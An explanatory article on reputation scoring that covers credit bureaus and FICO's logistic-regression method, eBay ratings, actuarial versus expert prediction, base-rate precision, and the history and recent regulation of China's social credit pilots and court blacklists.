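# When Does Scoring People's Reputation Become Harmful or Illegal? Credit Scores, Platform Ratings, Social Credit and AI Assistants

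## What is a reputation score, and what is it for?

A reputation score is a number, rank or label that sums up a person's past conduct or traits and that others use to decide how to treat them. The most familiar example is the credit score, which uses a person's financial records to estimate how likely they are to repay a debt. Online marketplaces score their buyers and sellers, and public authorities score people's risk of committing welfare fraud or reoffending. Companies that offer AI assistants face a related question about how to treat their users, because they know little about the huge numbers of people they serve, and a few of those people want help doing harm.

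Reputation scores can be grouped by who keeps them. Lenders keep credit scores, as do credit bureaus, the firms that collect records of loans and payments and supply them to lenders. In the United States, each of the three national bureaus held records on roughly 225 million people, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Platforms keep scores that come mostly from users. On the auction site eBay, buyer and seller could rate each other after a sale, and the site showed a running total beside each screen name. States also keep scores and lists. The best-known example is China's social credit system, a collection of state registers, blacklists, company ratings and local point schemes, with no single national score for each citizen. The legal scholar Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, calls the system far from fully implemented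 and points out that European authorities score people too.

### Dealing with strangers

Lenders, online buyers and benefit offices all have to make decisions about people whose past they cannot see. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) explains that people who deal with each other repeatedly learn from experience who is able and honest. They also expect to meet again, which gives each of them a reason to behave well now; the political scientist Robert Axelrod called this the "shadow of the future". Strangers have no shared history and don't expect to meet again, so one can gain by cheating the other and leaving.

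If buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, they will not pay full price to anyone, so the careful sellers drop out and eventually only the worst remain. The economist George Akerlof described this "market for lemons" in 1970. A public score can reverse the process, because even a seller who may never meet the same buyer again has to think about later buyers who will see the score.

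Before there were scores, people relied on acquaintance, references and gossip. Resnick and colleagues add that people had their standing in church and civic life to lose if they behaved badly. This system was in some ways generous in the early United States. According to an American Historical Association essay (2017) on the historian Josh Lauer's book *Creditworthy*, a man known for honesty and hard work could usually borrow there even if he owned little, while lenders in the Old World wanted land or inherited wealth as security. But American lenders extended this trust to white men, and it depended on knowing the borrower. As the population grew and moved around, lenders knew fewer of their borrowers. Lauer, writing in Financial History (2017), quotes an 1895 credit textbook: "We have lost the personal equation of our customers".

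Merchants and lenders responded by pooling information, first in blacklists of debtors and later in the files of credit bureaus. A person still decided who got credit. In department stores, credit managers interviewed applicants and looked them over. In retail banks, according to Leyshon and Thrift's *Lists come alive* (1999), the local manager and staff held the knowledge of the market.

### The case for scoring over discretion

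Lauer told Webb-Orenstein (2017), in *Democratizing Credit*, that credit managers believed experience gave them a sixth sense for a good borrower, and that judging people this way had "huge problems" of discrimination. Many managers resisted statistical scoring when it arrived, because calculating a person's creditworthiness sounded to them like quoting gambling odds.

Evidence against trusting a sixth sense about people came from prisons before credit scoring existed. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess, in the 1920s, listed 21 factors that might bear on whether a released prisoner in Illinois would offend again, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He gave each man a 0 or a 1 on each factor and added them up. One of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime,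 compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

Burgess then compared his sums with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the sums. Their predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the sums. The better psychiatrist on each question was therefore about as accurate as the sums. However, the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a prediction for every man.

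The psychologist Paul Meehl collected more such comparisons in a 1954 book, and later reviews confirmed the pattern. In one review of 136 predictions, mechanical methods beat expert judgment by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of cases, the two were close in 48 percent, and experts clearly won in under 6 percent. In a second review, of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52 percent of cases and experts in 10 percent.

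Recht accepts all this but still calls the contest rigged, for a mathematical reason. If everyone with the same recorded data must get the same forecast, and judges grade forecasters on their average performance, then the best forecast for each group with identical data depends only on the share of that group who turn out to have the outcome. If 30 of 100 applicants with a certain file default, and the grade is the squared gap between forecast and result, the best possible forecast for each of them is 30 percent. A human can beat that only by knowing something missing from the file. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays and has just broken his leg. An observer would cut the forecast to nearly zero, but the statistical table doesn't include broken legs. Meehl replied that one can count how often such exceptions prove right, and the reviews suggest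 that experts gain little from them on average.

The Federal Reserve notes that scoring lets a loan applicant's strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, whereas loan officers often apply criteria as hurdles, so that one failure ends the application. Two officers may also weigh the same facts differently. Once a lender has paid for a model, a few million applications cost little more to assess than a few hundred. The Federal Reserve (2010) has since argued that well-constructed scoring promotes fair lending by limiting lenders' discretion. There is some evidence that removing discretion can help. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied US pandemic loans on which the lenders bore no credit risk, and found that banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their processing. The study examined automated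 paperwork, so it is only indirect evidence about scores.

Borrowers who had fallen behind after an illness or a lost job could once explain this to the credit manager, and Lauer observes that the score includes none of that context. The historical case for scoring is strong on accuracy and consistency across many people, but much weaker for a person whose unusual circumstances the score leaves out.

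### Record, rating, prediction and blacklist

People use "score" loosely for four things that go wrong in different ways.

A record describes past events, such as a loan opened in March or a payment missed in June, and it can be false or incomplete. US credit bureaus do not store scores in their records, but calculate a score when a lender asks for one.

A rating expresses other people's opinion of someone. An eBay user, for example, could give a trading partner 1, 0 or −1. Raters' motives are a greater danger here than false facts. Resnick and colleagues describe buyers who withhold criticism for fear of a bad rating in return, and suggest that groups of sellers might praise one another to inflate their totals.

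A prediction is an estimate of what someone will do, based on what similar people did. It can be well founded and still wrong about the individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Meehl disagreed with him about whether such figures are useful, but Allport was right that the figure describes a group.

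A blacklist is a list of people or firms found to have broken a rule, who then face set restrictions. A person or firm is either on the list or off it, so no probability is involved. The finding can be wrong, or the restrictions can be too harsh.

People often use one kind of score as if it were another. Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined eBay data from 1999 and found that feedback was almost always positive. Users' rating profiles predicted their later conduct, but the net total that eBay displayed was far from the best predictor available. Buyers who treated that total as a forecast were relying on a sum of opinions that predicted conduct only moderately well.

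### One score in five steps

When a person applies for a consumer loan, for example, five steps lie between their past and the lender's answer, and harm can occur at any of them.

A credit bureau first collects records. No law requires American creditors to report, so a loan repaid on time may never appear. Each bureau also has its own rules for matching an entry to a person when the identifying number is missing or wrong. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three bureaus (FICO, the best-known score, runs from 300 to 850). They read the gap as a sign of arbitrary scoring, but part of it probably arises because the bureaus hold different records on the same person.

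Someone then chooses which outcome to predict and which facts to predict it from. A lender can observe default fairly directly. Courts want to predict who will commit a crime, but the data they have is on arrests. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that this data is likely to be biased against Black people because of over-policing. More data does not fix a bad choice at this step. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) imagine an engineer whose hiring model marks women down. Collecting many more examples of women doesn't help, because the model learns from human ratings of candidates and those ratings are biased.

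To compute the score, the builder divides past borrowers into those who repaid and those who did not, then weights each characteristic by how well it separates the two groups. A new applicant's score is calculated from their characteristics using those weights. A single set of weights may fit some groups badly, and the weights become less accurate as the population changes. The sample also includes only people who received loans, so it provides little or no evidence about those whom lenders turned away.

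Someone has to set a threshold to turn an estimated probability into a decision. Wang and colleagues give the example of a US tool for deciding which defendants to hold before trial. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool, so the risk thresholds are badly wrong for those places and courts detain too many people.

Last, someone attaches a consequence to the score. The lender may refuse the applicant or charge more, and a higher price can make repayment less likely, so the score can help cause the default it was meant to forecast. American bureaus also sell reports to employers and insurers, which raises the problem of context transfer, the use of data from one part of a person's life to decide how others treat that person in an unrelated part.

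Mistakes from the early steps remain to the end if the applicant cannot find them. In a case Genicot describes, a lender refused credit to a German woman after buying her score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked what data the bureau held on her and demanded that it erase the errors. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent, described its method in general terms, and withheld the rest as a business secret.

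### Where machine learning enters

Much reputation scoring needs no machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples. eBay calculates its total by addition and subtraction, and Amazon displayed an average. A blacklist applies a written rule. Credit scores are based on statistics, which lenders have used since the late 1950s.

Wang and colleagues use college admissions to distinguish three kinds of automation. A college can program a fixed rule, such as a minimum test score plus one extracurricular activity. It can train a model to imitate its admissions officers' past decisions, including their prejudices. Or it can train a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. The second and third kinds use machine learning, which allows many more variables, often taken from people's phones and browsing.

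Adding inputs or complexity to a scoring model can improve its accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a simple model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137 inputs. FICO tried complex models, found them only slightly better than simpler ones, and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them.

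Scores based on simple arithmetic can do harm too. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a system that applied ordinary statistics to doctors' certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation to identify children at risk of disability. A flag could lead to compulsory referral to special education, and the system flagged children from the poorest families more often. The outcry helped bring about a 1978 French law against decisions made by automated processing alone. The method matters more in today's law, because the European Union's ban on social scoring covers only AI systems.

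### How often a flag is right

Any score that flags people will flag some of them wrongly, and how many depends heavily on how rare the trait is. The base rate is the share of a population that really has the trait. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged as having it. Precision is the share of flagged people who really have it:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

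The detection rate is the share of people with the trait whom the score flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it flags. The numerator is therefore the share of the whole population flagged correctly, and the denominator is the share flagged at all. When the trait is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones, because so many people lack the trait. If 1 person in 100 has the trait, and a score flags 90 percent of those people and 5 percent of everyone else, precision is about 15 percent.

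Burgess's 51 percent was a measure of precision, so about half the men he marked as likely violators kept their parole. If he had flagged only men with fewer than five points, about three in four of them would have been violators, but he would have found only 19 violators that way. How much precision a scorer needs depends on what happens to the people flagged. At 15 percent precision, most of them have done nothing wrong. A phone call to check the facts would take a few minutes of their time, while an automatic ban would shut them out.

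## What did China's social credit pilots do?

China does not give every citizen a national score, but several separate programmes led to the common belief abroad that it does. Chinese courts publish the names of debtors who ignore judgments, and airlines then refuse to sell those people tickets. Some cities have given residents points for volunteering and taken points away for traffic offences. A private company shows its customers a three-digit credit score on their phones. Different bodies ran these programmes, using different data for different purposes, and nobody merged the results into one number.

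The central government's first aims were mostly commercial. A 2006 policy document focused on loan repayments, taxes, contracts and product quality, according to a former central bank official cited in Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an 'Everything Bucket'* (2019). But the term "social credit" had no agreed limits. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) reports that in the late 2000s some authorities saw it as an aid to lending and others as a way to monitor people and firms. Local officials were free to experiment, and some hoped that records of conduct would improve people's morals.

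The State Council, China's cabinet, set out a national social credit programme in 2014, available in English as DigiChina's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*. The country already had a nationwide database of financial credit, and ministries had begun to evaluate firms in their own industries. The original plan did not include an all-encompassing score, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Most of the work went into digital files that track whether people and companies obey the law.

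### Four programmes under one name

Courts and government agencies run the blacklists. After one of them lists a person or firm, other agencies add their own restrictions, a practice called joint punishment. Under instructions from the State Council (2016), the listing department starts the process, a national platform passes on the information, and each department that receives it applies the restrictions within its power. A firm that evades tax might lose the chance to issue shares, bid for public contracts or obtain a production permit, and the managers responsible can also face penalties.

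No one combines listings into a total score, and good conduct elsewhere does not cancel a listing. Outsiders easily pictured a low score that follows a person everywhere because one listing can affect so many areas of life. In the company system, a firm that one agency blacklists also loses its place on every "redlist" of model firms, according to the law firm CMS.

Companies receive grades from several authorities. The tax authorities use five grades (A, B, M, C and D), and customs sorts firms into three ranks. More than 40 bodies help develop the corporate system, and as of April 2026 no firm had a single overall score, according to CMS. Much of the official discussion of ratings is about companies, but some foreign readers thought it was about citizens.

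Municipal point schemes come closest to the popular picture of social credit because they scored residents. In Suzhou, residents could raise their "Osmanthus score", named after the city flower, by giving blood or volunteering, and could lose points by defaulting on a loan, committing a crime or breaking traffic rules. Caixin Global describes how local authorities added their own social credit ratings to a system that had begun with finance. Each version had its own rules and applied in one place, so an account of one pilot city is a poor guide to the rest of the country.

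Sesame Credit is a commercial product that Ant Financial (now Ant Group), an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched in 2015 for users of its payment app Alipay. Scores run from 350 to 950 and draw on people's payment history, purchases and contacts, among other things. A high score lets a customer rent a bicycle or book a hotel room without a deposit. The launch came only months after the State Council's 2014 programme, and many reports treated the two as one project. Sesame Credit did use the courts' list of debtors to lower the scores of people on it, but the state did not adopt Sesame's score as its rating of citizens. In 2015 the central bank invited Ant and seven other firms to prepare consumer credit services, but it did not license any of them individually at the time. In 2018 it licensed a joint venture in which all eight held shares.

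### Suining, 2010

Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began scoring its residents in January 2010. In 2007 it was the third most populous of the province's 52 county-level areas and the poorest per head. County leaders partly blamed residents for the poverty. A 2009 book from the local Communist Party committee called them "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious", as Knight recounts. The party secretary, Wang Tianqi, thought better morals would help bring growth and investment.

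Officials consulted the public by going door to door, holding meetings and gathering 5,000 questionnaires, and they revised the plan 19 times. The final rules gave each person 1,000 points and listed 29 acts that would change the total by between 10 and 100 points. People lost 35 points for counterfeiting or breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic offence or theft, and 100 for libel or spreading false information. They gained 100 points for a national award (Shang, 2010, *New law allows public posting of citizens' credit records*) and smaller amounts for volunteering or helping to look after orphans.

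The county planned to grade residents every quarter on their point totals. Anyone above 970 points got an A and anyone below 600 got a D. A resident with nothing on file therefore had an A, but one unauthorised birth was enough to lose it. Shang describes a man who lost 420 points for missing 14 loan repayments in January and February, which works out at 30 points each. That left him with 580 points and a D.

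In Suining, residents graded A were supposed to get priority in promotion, school admission and applications for social security. Those graded D could not get a business licence or help from the community. Someone with unpaid loans could therefore lose support that had nothing to do with borrowing. This is a clear example of context transfer.

Few people were rated that low. The ratings covered 1.3 million residents, according to Shine's *County publicly rates its residents A-D*, and Shine's *New evaluation system gets low marks* reports that only 24 of them had a C or a D by late March. Publishing the results did more harm. Officials released interim results in March, before the first quarter ended, to get more people interested. The first list, on 15 March, had 812 names, according to Global Voices' *China county citizens subject to moral appraisal* (2010). Together the first two batches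 recorded 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, and the names, addresses and scores of the people concerned appeared online and on the front page of the local newspaper.

The county had given special access to reporters from the Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper known for its investigations, and they wrote a scathing account. Some later critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that occupying forces issued during the Second Sino-Japanese War. A professor of civil law told Shang that publishing such private information was illegal. Internet users pointed out that the people with extra points were mostly officials. Despite the questionnaires, most residents had never heard of the scheme, including people whose names were on the lists.

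The scores were calculated by adding and subtracting values that a committee had chosen. The published rules included no test of whether those values measured trustworthiness, though Zhu Pinwu, who ran the county's credit office, called the scores "scientifically calculated". The county also published a 10,000-word defence of itself, which disappeared from the internet several days later.

Knight found that the county then reformed the scheme, although English-language accounts often say it was closed. Officials dropped the deductions for a handful of acts and kept the exact changes secret from the press. Even so, the province's 2015 plan encouraged other counties to build their own systems.

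### Rongcheng

Foreign reporters most often visited the pilot in Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province that began scoring residents in about 2014. Simina Mistreanu described it in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, a 2018 article in Foreign Policy magazine. The scheme covered the city's 740,000 adults without requiring them to sign up. As in Suining, everyone started with 1,000 points, which gave them an A, in the middle of a scale from AAA to D.

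People lost five points for a traffic ticket. They gained 30 for a city-level award, such as one for heroism, and five for a smaller award from a government department. They could also gain points by volunteering or giving to charity. Those with good grades could rent public bicycles without a deposit, pay less for winter heating and borrow from banks on better terms. Those with low grades could miss out on these benefits and attract closer official attention.

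Neighbourhoods could add their own rules. One that Mistreanu visited had penalties for illegally spreading religion, mistreating family members and defaming others online. A neighbourhood committee deducting points for religious activity is very different from a lender recording a missed payment, even if both call the result credit. The religious rule came from a few local organisers, not a national standard, so it is better evidence of how much freedom the pilots had than of what Beijing had ordered.

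Rongcheng avoided a scandal on the scale of Suining's, perhaps because most people had so little at stake. But Chinese legal scholars and commentators objected to the trend of attaching points and penalties to any conduct that officials disliked. In July 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that leads social credit work, announced that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. According to MERICS, the pilots that tried to influence behaviour beyond what the law required had either ended or become voluntary by 2021. Rongcheng kept its score as a voluntary programme focused on rewards.

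### From an unpaid judgment to a refused ticket

The court blacklist has affected far more people than any point scheme. In November 2019, the authorities used it to bar Wang Sicong, the son of a billionaire property developer, from first-class flights, high-speed trains and luxury purchases after he failed to repay a debt. Groot writes in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares* that Wang's name also appeared on a public blacklist.

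A case of this kind starts with an ordinary lawsuit. If the creditor wins and the debtor misses the payment deadline, the creditor can ask the court to enforce the judgment. The court then orders the debtor to pay. If the debtor has the means but still does not pay, or hides assets, the court can add the debtor's name to a list that the Supreme People's Court created in 2013. The court can also restrict the debtor's spending. Airlines and the railway operator receive the debtor's identity number, and their booking systems refuse to sell the debtor flights or seats on high-speed trains.

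The State Council's 2016 instructions also restrict buying property, going on holiday, staying in starred hotels and leaving the country. The restrictions apply to people who can meet their obligations but do not, and there is an obvious logic to stopping them from spending on luxuries while they owe money. In some places the courts also shame debtors. Groot describes public screens that show a debtor's face when the person is nearby, and alerts sent to the phones of people in the area.

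Under rules that the Supreme People's Court revised in 2017, a court must remove a debtor from the list within three working days of full payment. Otherwise a listing normally lasts two years, and the court can add one to three more if the debtor used violence to resist enforcement or broke several of the rules. A person who believes the listing is a mistake can ask the same court to correct it and, if the court refuses, take the matter to the next higher court.

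This gives debtors more chance to contest a decision than Suining did, but only if they know they have been listed. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that Li Xiaolin, a lawyer, was away on a work trip when he discovered that he could not buy a plane ticket home. A court had put him on the list because it decided that an apology it had ordered him to make in an earlier case was insincere. Sincerity is much harder for a court to judge, or for the person to prove, than whether a debt has been paid.

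China's national credit information centre reported that, by the end of 2018, the system had blocked about 17.5 million purchases of air tickets and 5.5 million purchases of high-speed rail tickets. These figures count refusals, so a debtor who tried to book ten flights would appear ten times. Groot writes that the authorities had punished some 23 million people in the same way as Wang, but that number is almost certainly the sum of these two counts of refusals.

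The Supreme People's Court reported to the legislature in March 2025 that courts made about 2.46 million new listings in 2024, down 23 percent from the year before and the first fall in a decade. Courts also cleared about 2.82 million entries in 2024 through credit repair, the procedure for removing a bad record.

Officials say the list makes debtors pay. The credit information centre reported that 3.51 million debtors had met their obligations by the end of 2018. Some of them would have paid anyway, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many.

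### What the records contain, and what the public thinks

For their 2019 paper *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, Severin Engelmann and colleagues collected 194,829 records of conduct from Beijing's official social credit website and 942 reports about citizens' behaviour from the national site, Credit China. They then compared blacklist entries with redlist entries, which praise good conduct. Most blacklist entries explained in detail what the person or firm had done and how that led to the sanction. Redlist entries were vaguer about what had earned the praise.

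That pattern fits a system of law enforcement better than a general measure of virtue. A debtor can see from the entry which judgment is unpaid, but someone who wants to be a model citizen learns little about how to become one. The study covered only what officials chose to post, so it could not show how often the entries were wrong or what agencies share privately.

Surveys have found strong public support for social credit in China. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*. Eighty percent approved of social credit systems, 1 percent disapproved and the rest were neutral. Approval was highest among older people and among richer, better-educated city dwellers.

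People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticise a government programme in a survey, which is a good reason to discount these numbers somewhat. Many respondents were also probably thinking of the benefits of commercial systems, such as hotel rooms without deposits, when they said they approved. More than 80 percent used a commercial system such as Sesame Credit, but only 7 percent knew that they were part of a local government scheme.

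In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Kostka and Cao Xun tested whether approval of the system depends on what people know about it. They randomly assigned 750 college students in three regions of China to read about the system's potential for repression, its role in keeping social order, or neither. Students who read about repression supported the system significantly less than those who read neither message. Reading about social order made no significant difference, perhaps because students had already heard that message so often.

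The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the drop in support must come from the information and not from a prior difference between the groups. Students are an unusual sample, and the experiment cannot show how long the effect would last. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the 80 percent support Kostka found as informed consent. Much of that support came from people who did not know they were in a government scheme, and at least some of it weakens when people hear about uses that state media leave out.

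### The myth and the fear of political control

Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer at Yale who translates Chinese legislation, was one of the first to check the popular story against the official documents. In *Untrustworthy: Social Credit Isn't What You Think It Is* (2019), he argued that foreign writers had combined unrelated programmes into one imaginary score. The documents mostly describe agencies enforcing existing law and sharing their records. Vincent Brussee, then an analyst at MERICS, similarly argued in *China's Social Credit Score: Untangling Myth from Reality* (2022) that the system is fragmented, much less digital than commonly believed, and aimed mainly at companies.

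MERICS also found thousands of documents regulating the system, no clear definition of "credit", and large regional differences in how officials apply it. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the Made in China Journal, argues that Western coverage had a double standard. It points out that The Economist praised lenders in developing countries for using psychometric tests and personal digital data months before it ran alarmed headlines about digital authoritarianism in China.

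Many who accept all this, including Human Rights Watch, still regard social credit as a tool of political control. Knight (2020), in *Technologies of Risk and Discipline in China's Social Credit System*, describes the system as part of the party-state's use of technology to consolidate and expand its power. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published an analysis contrasting Western financial scores with a Chinese plan that reaches almost every area of social life.

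The strongest evidence for this view is in the official texts. The State Council's 2016 list of serious offences includes tax fraud and unsafe food, but also "gathering a mob to bring social order into chaos" and gravely damaging order in cyberspace. Authorities could apply either description to a protest or an unwelcome article. In Suining, residents lost more points for false or libellous statements than for theft. Authorities can also extend the system to new tasks quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, agencies issued a rush of directives that used it to enforce health rules. The journalist Liu Hu, who had made accusations of corruption, lost a defamation case and found in 2017 that the court blacklist prevented him from booking a flight.

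Daum and Brussee are right about the score, but social credit could still be a means of political control, because a government can use a blacklist to punish critics without scoring anyone. In Liu's case, the defamation judgment was the political element, and the blacklist made its consequences much heavier. The published evidence contains few cases like his, compared with millions of listings for ordinary debts. The documents show that officials could use social credit against dissent on a large scale, but there is little evidence that they have. China also has police, censors and camera networks to suppress dissent, and these work without social credit.

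The documented schemes used very little artificial intelligence. Suining's software applied a fixed table of points, and a Shenzhen company supplied it as part of a project that cost 800,000 yuan, then about $117,000. In Rongcheng, people reported deeds and a rulebook set the value of each deed. A court blacklist needs a judge's finding and an identity number. The databases can be huge, but storing records does not require machine prediction. Jiangsu's credit information centre held 6.9 billion pieces of information by the end of 2020, about four-fifths of them on individuals. Official documents set out larger ambitions, such as using "big data methods" to supervise companies, and *Trust is good, control is better* largely describes how often such technological visions clashed with what officials managed to build. Sesame Credit probably used more sophisticated statistics than any of the government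 schemes.

The EU's guidelines give a municipality that scores its residents as an example of social scoring, but the EU's ban covers only AI systems, so it would probably not apply to Suining's fixed table of points.

### How the law has changed

Local officials created penalties faster than the central government regulated them, and the central government has been trying to catch up since 2020. At a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Keqiang on 25 November that year, ministers decided that blacklists of serious offenders should cover only people who gravely endanger public health and safety, seriously undermine fair competition or disrupt normal social order. Agencies could not widen the lists without authorisation, and penalties had to have a legal basis and be proportionate to the offence. The ministers also decided that nobody should force banks, trade associations or news media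 to punish people on a list, and they told local governments to overhaul their existing measures.

The government planned to follow the pilots with a national law, and published a draft for comment on 14 November 2022. According to CMS, the draft mostly gave instructions to the agencies that run the system, with fines for officials who breach their duties and a general rule that records of official decisions stay on file for five years. It would not have created a unified score.

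Four years later, the draft is still not law. NPC Observer's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan lists dozens of bills for review or preparation, but not this one. The committee adopted several laws on 6 November 2026, and People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not mention one on social credit.

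Meanwhile, provinces and cities have passed their own regulations. Chaoyang, a city in the north-east, adopted one in June 2026, and the provincial legislature approved it in July. The Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee's *Social Credit Regulations* (2026) define social credit as acting in good faith and meeting legal and contractual obligations. On paper, this definition is much narrower than Suining's attempt to grade moral character.

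In March 2025, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (reproduced with a translation in Backer 2025), the most important national text on social credit since 2014. Local authorities may still evaluate individuals, but they may use the results only to help decide on rewards, and the evaluations may not include private matters or information unrelated to credit. Under this rule, Suining could not have refused someone a business licence because of a D grade.

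The Opinions also require a legal or policy basis for every blacklist and penalty. A measure that takes away someone's rights or adds to their duties must be based on a law or formal regulation, not just a central policy document. Local regulations count, so a city that can pass them keeps some freedom to create penalties.

In other respects the Opinions expand the system. They call for new blacklists covering property, labour, the internet sector and long-term energy contracts. People on a list of serious offenders can lose access to government funds and civil service jobs. Online platforms are to restrict merchants who break the law, and officials are to increase "credit supervision" of livestreamers and independent media accounts. The clause on independent media gives some support to concerns about speech. Backer thinks the system is still meant to reach well beyond markets, though the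 approach has become more cautious.

A revised national catalogue limits public credit information to 13 categories, and a companion list sets out 14 kinds of penalty, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026). *Promoting Honesty with More Effective Incentives* (2026), an editorial from the business news outlet Yicai, describes the penalty list as an attempt to stop local governments and departments from adding their own punishments, and to keep one lapse from following a person for life.

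New credit repair rules, which took effect on 1 April 2026, sort bad records into three levels, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. A serious record, such as the loss of a licence or a place on a list of serious offenders, stays public for one to three years. A less serious one, such as a large fine, stays public for three months to a year. Minor records, such as warnings, last no more than three months, and the authorities may not display them at all. After the minimum period, a company that has corrected its conduct can apply for early removal, and the Credit China website should reply within ten working days, or twenty if the case is complex. Otherwise, the record is removed automatically at the end of the maximum period. A company that submits false documents gets a new entry that lasts three years.

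China is moving towards a unified national rating for companies. A State Council plan released on 2 April 2026 divides firms into four grades, from A to D (translated in Backer, 2026, *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*). The NDRC is to judge each firm's overall record, and ministries are to base their industry ratings on that judgment. A firm with an overall D cannot get an A from any industry regulator. The rules must be public, firms can object to their grade, and authorities may not use grades to withhold public services that a firm is legally due. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to remove local company ratings that do not follow the national rules.

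Penalties for serious offenders are spreading to new sectors. In July 2026, China's main financial regulator issued trial rules, effective October, that blacklist severe violators for three years, according to Caixin Global's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026).

Where the newest national measures cover individuals, they mostly reward them. In November 2026 the NDRC and the central bank issued a list of more than 200 incentives for people and organisations that official bodies have recognised as trustworthy, as Wei (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua. Government departments can offer them honours, faster paperwork and fewer inspections. Banks and internet companies are to provide easier financial services and membership perks. Airlines are to make flying more convenient for them, though they still turn away debtors on the court blacklist.

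## How does a credit score work, and when has it gone too far?

A credit score forecasts whether someone will repay a debt, so it can count against people who have never missed a payment. A Chinese court, by contrast, blacklists debtors for judgments they have not paid. FICO (2026), which designs the FICO score, reports that 90 percent of the top American lenders use it.

### What goes into the score

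FICO's formula calculates a credit score from a single file held by one of the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). FICO itself holds no one's records. For each loan or card, the file shows when the person opened it, the limit or amount, the balance and the payment history. It also lists bankruptcies, debts reported by collection agencies, and the lenders that asked to see the file in the past two years. The file includes names, addresses and employers only to identify the person, and the formula ignores them.

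To have a FICO score, a credit file needs at least one account that is six months old and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. Someone who has always paid cash therefore has no FICO score.

FICO publishes five groups of factors with approximate weights:

| Group | Weight | What the formula looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | How recent, how severe and how frequent late payments are; bankruptcies and collections |
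| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances, and the share of available credit in use |
| Length of history | 15% | Age of the oldest and newest accounts, and the average age |
| New credit | 10% | Recently opened accounts and recent applications |
| Credit mix | 10% | Whether the person has handled both cards and fixed loans |

The weights describe borrowers in general. How much a factor matters for one person depends on the rest of their file, so a new application affects the score more for someone with few accounts. A single recent late payment can do more damage than several old ones. Paying off a debt that has gone to a collection agency does not remove it from the file, where it stays for seven years.

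The formula leaves out income, savings, race, sex, age, marital status and place of residence, though a lender may ask about income separately. To allow for people who compare offers, it also excludes applications for mortgages, car loans and student loans made in the previous 30 days, and usually counts a cluster of older ones as a single application.

### From odds to points

FICO keeps its exact formula secret, but the textbook way to build a credit score is logistic regression, a statistical method that uses a set of facts to estimate the odds of an outcome. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) classes logistic regression among the models that a trained person can understand directly.

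For the builder of a score, default usually means falling at least 90 days behind. The odds are the number of past borrowers who repaid for each one who defaulted. At odds of 50 to 1, one borrower in 51 defaults, or about 2 percent. Logistic regression models the natural logarithm of those odds as a sum:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

Each x is a fact from the file, such as the number of late payments, and each b is its weight. A computer finds the weights that best fit what past borrowers did. Because the weights add up on a logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the odds. A weight of −0.69, for example, halves the odds whatever else is in the file.

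Logarithms are awkward to read, so the builder converts them to points. The following scale is a textbook illustration and not FICO's own:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Suppose the builder wants 600 points to mean odds of 50 to 1, and each doubling of the odds to add 20 points. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to their logarithm, so the factor is 20 / ln 2, or about 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or about 487. An applicant with odds of 100 to 1 gets 620 points, and one with odds of 25 to 1 gets 580. A late payment that halves the odds lowers the score by 20 points.

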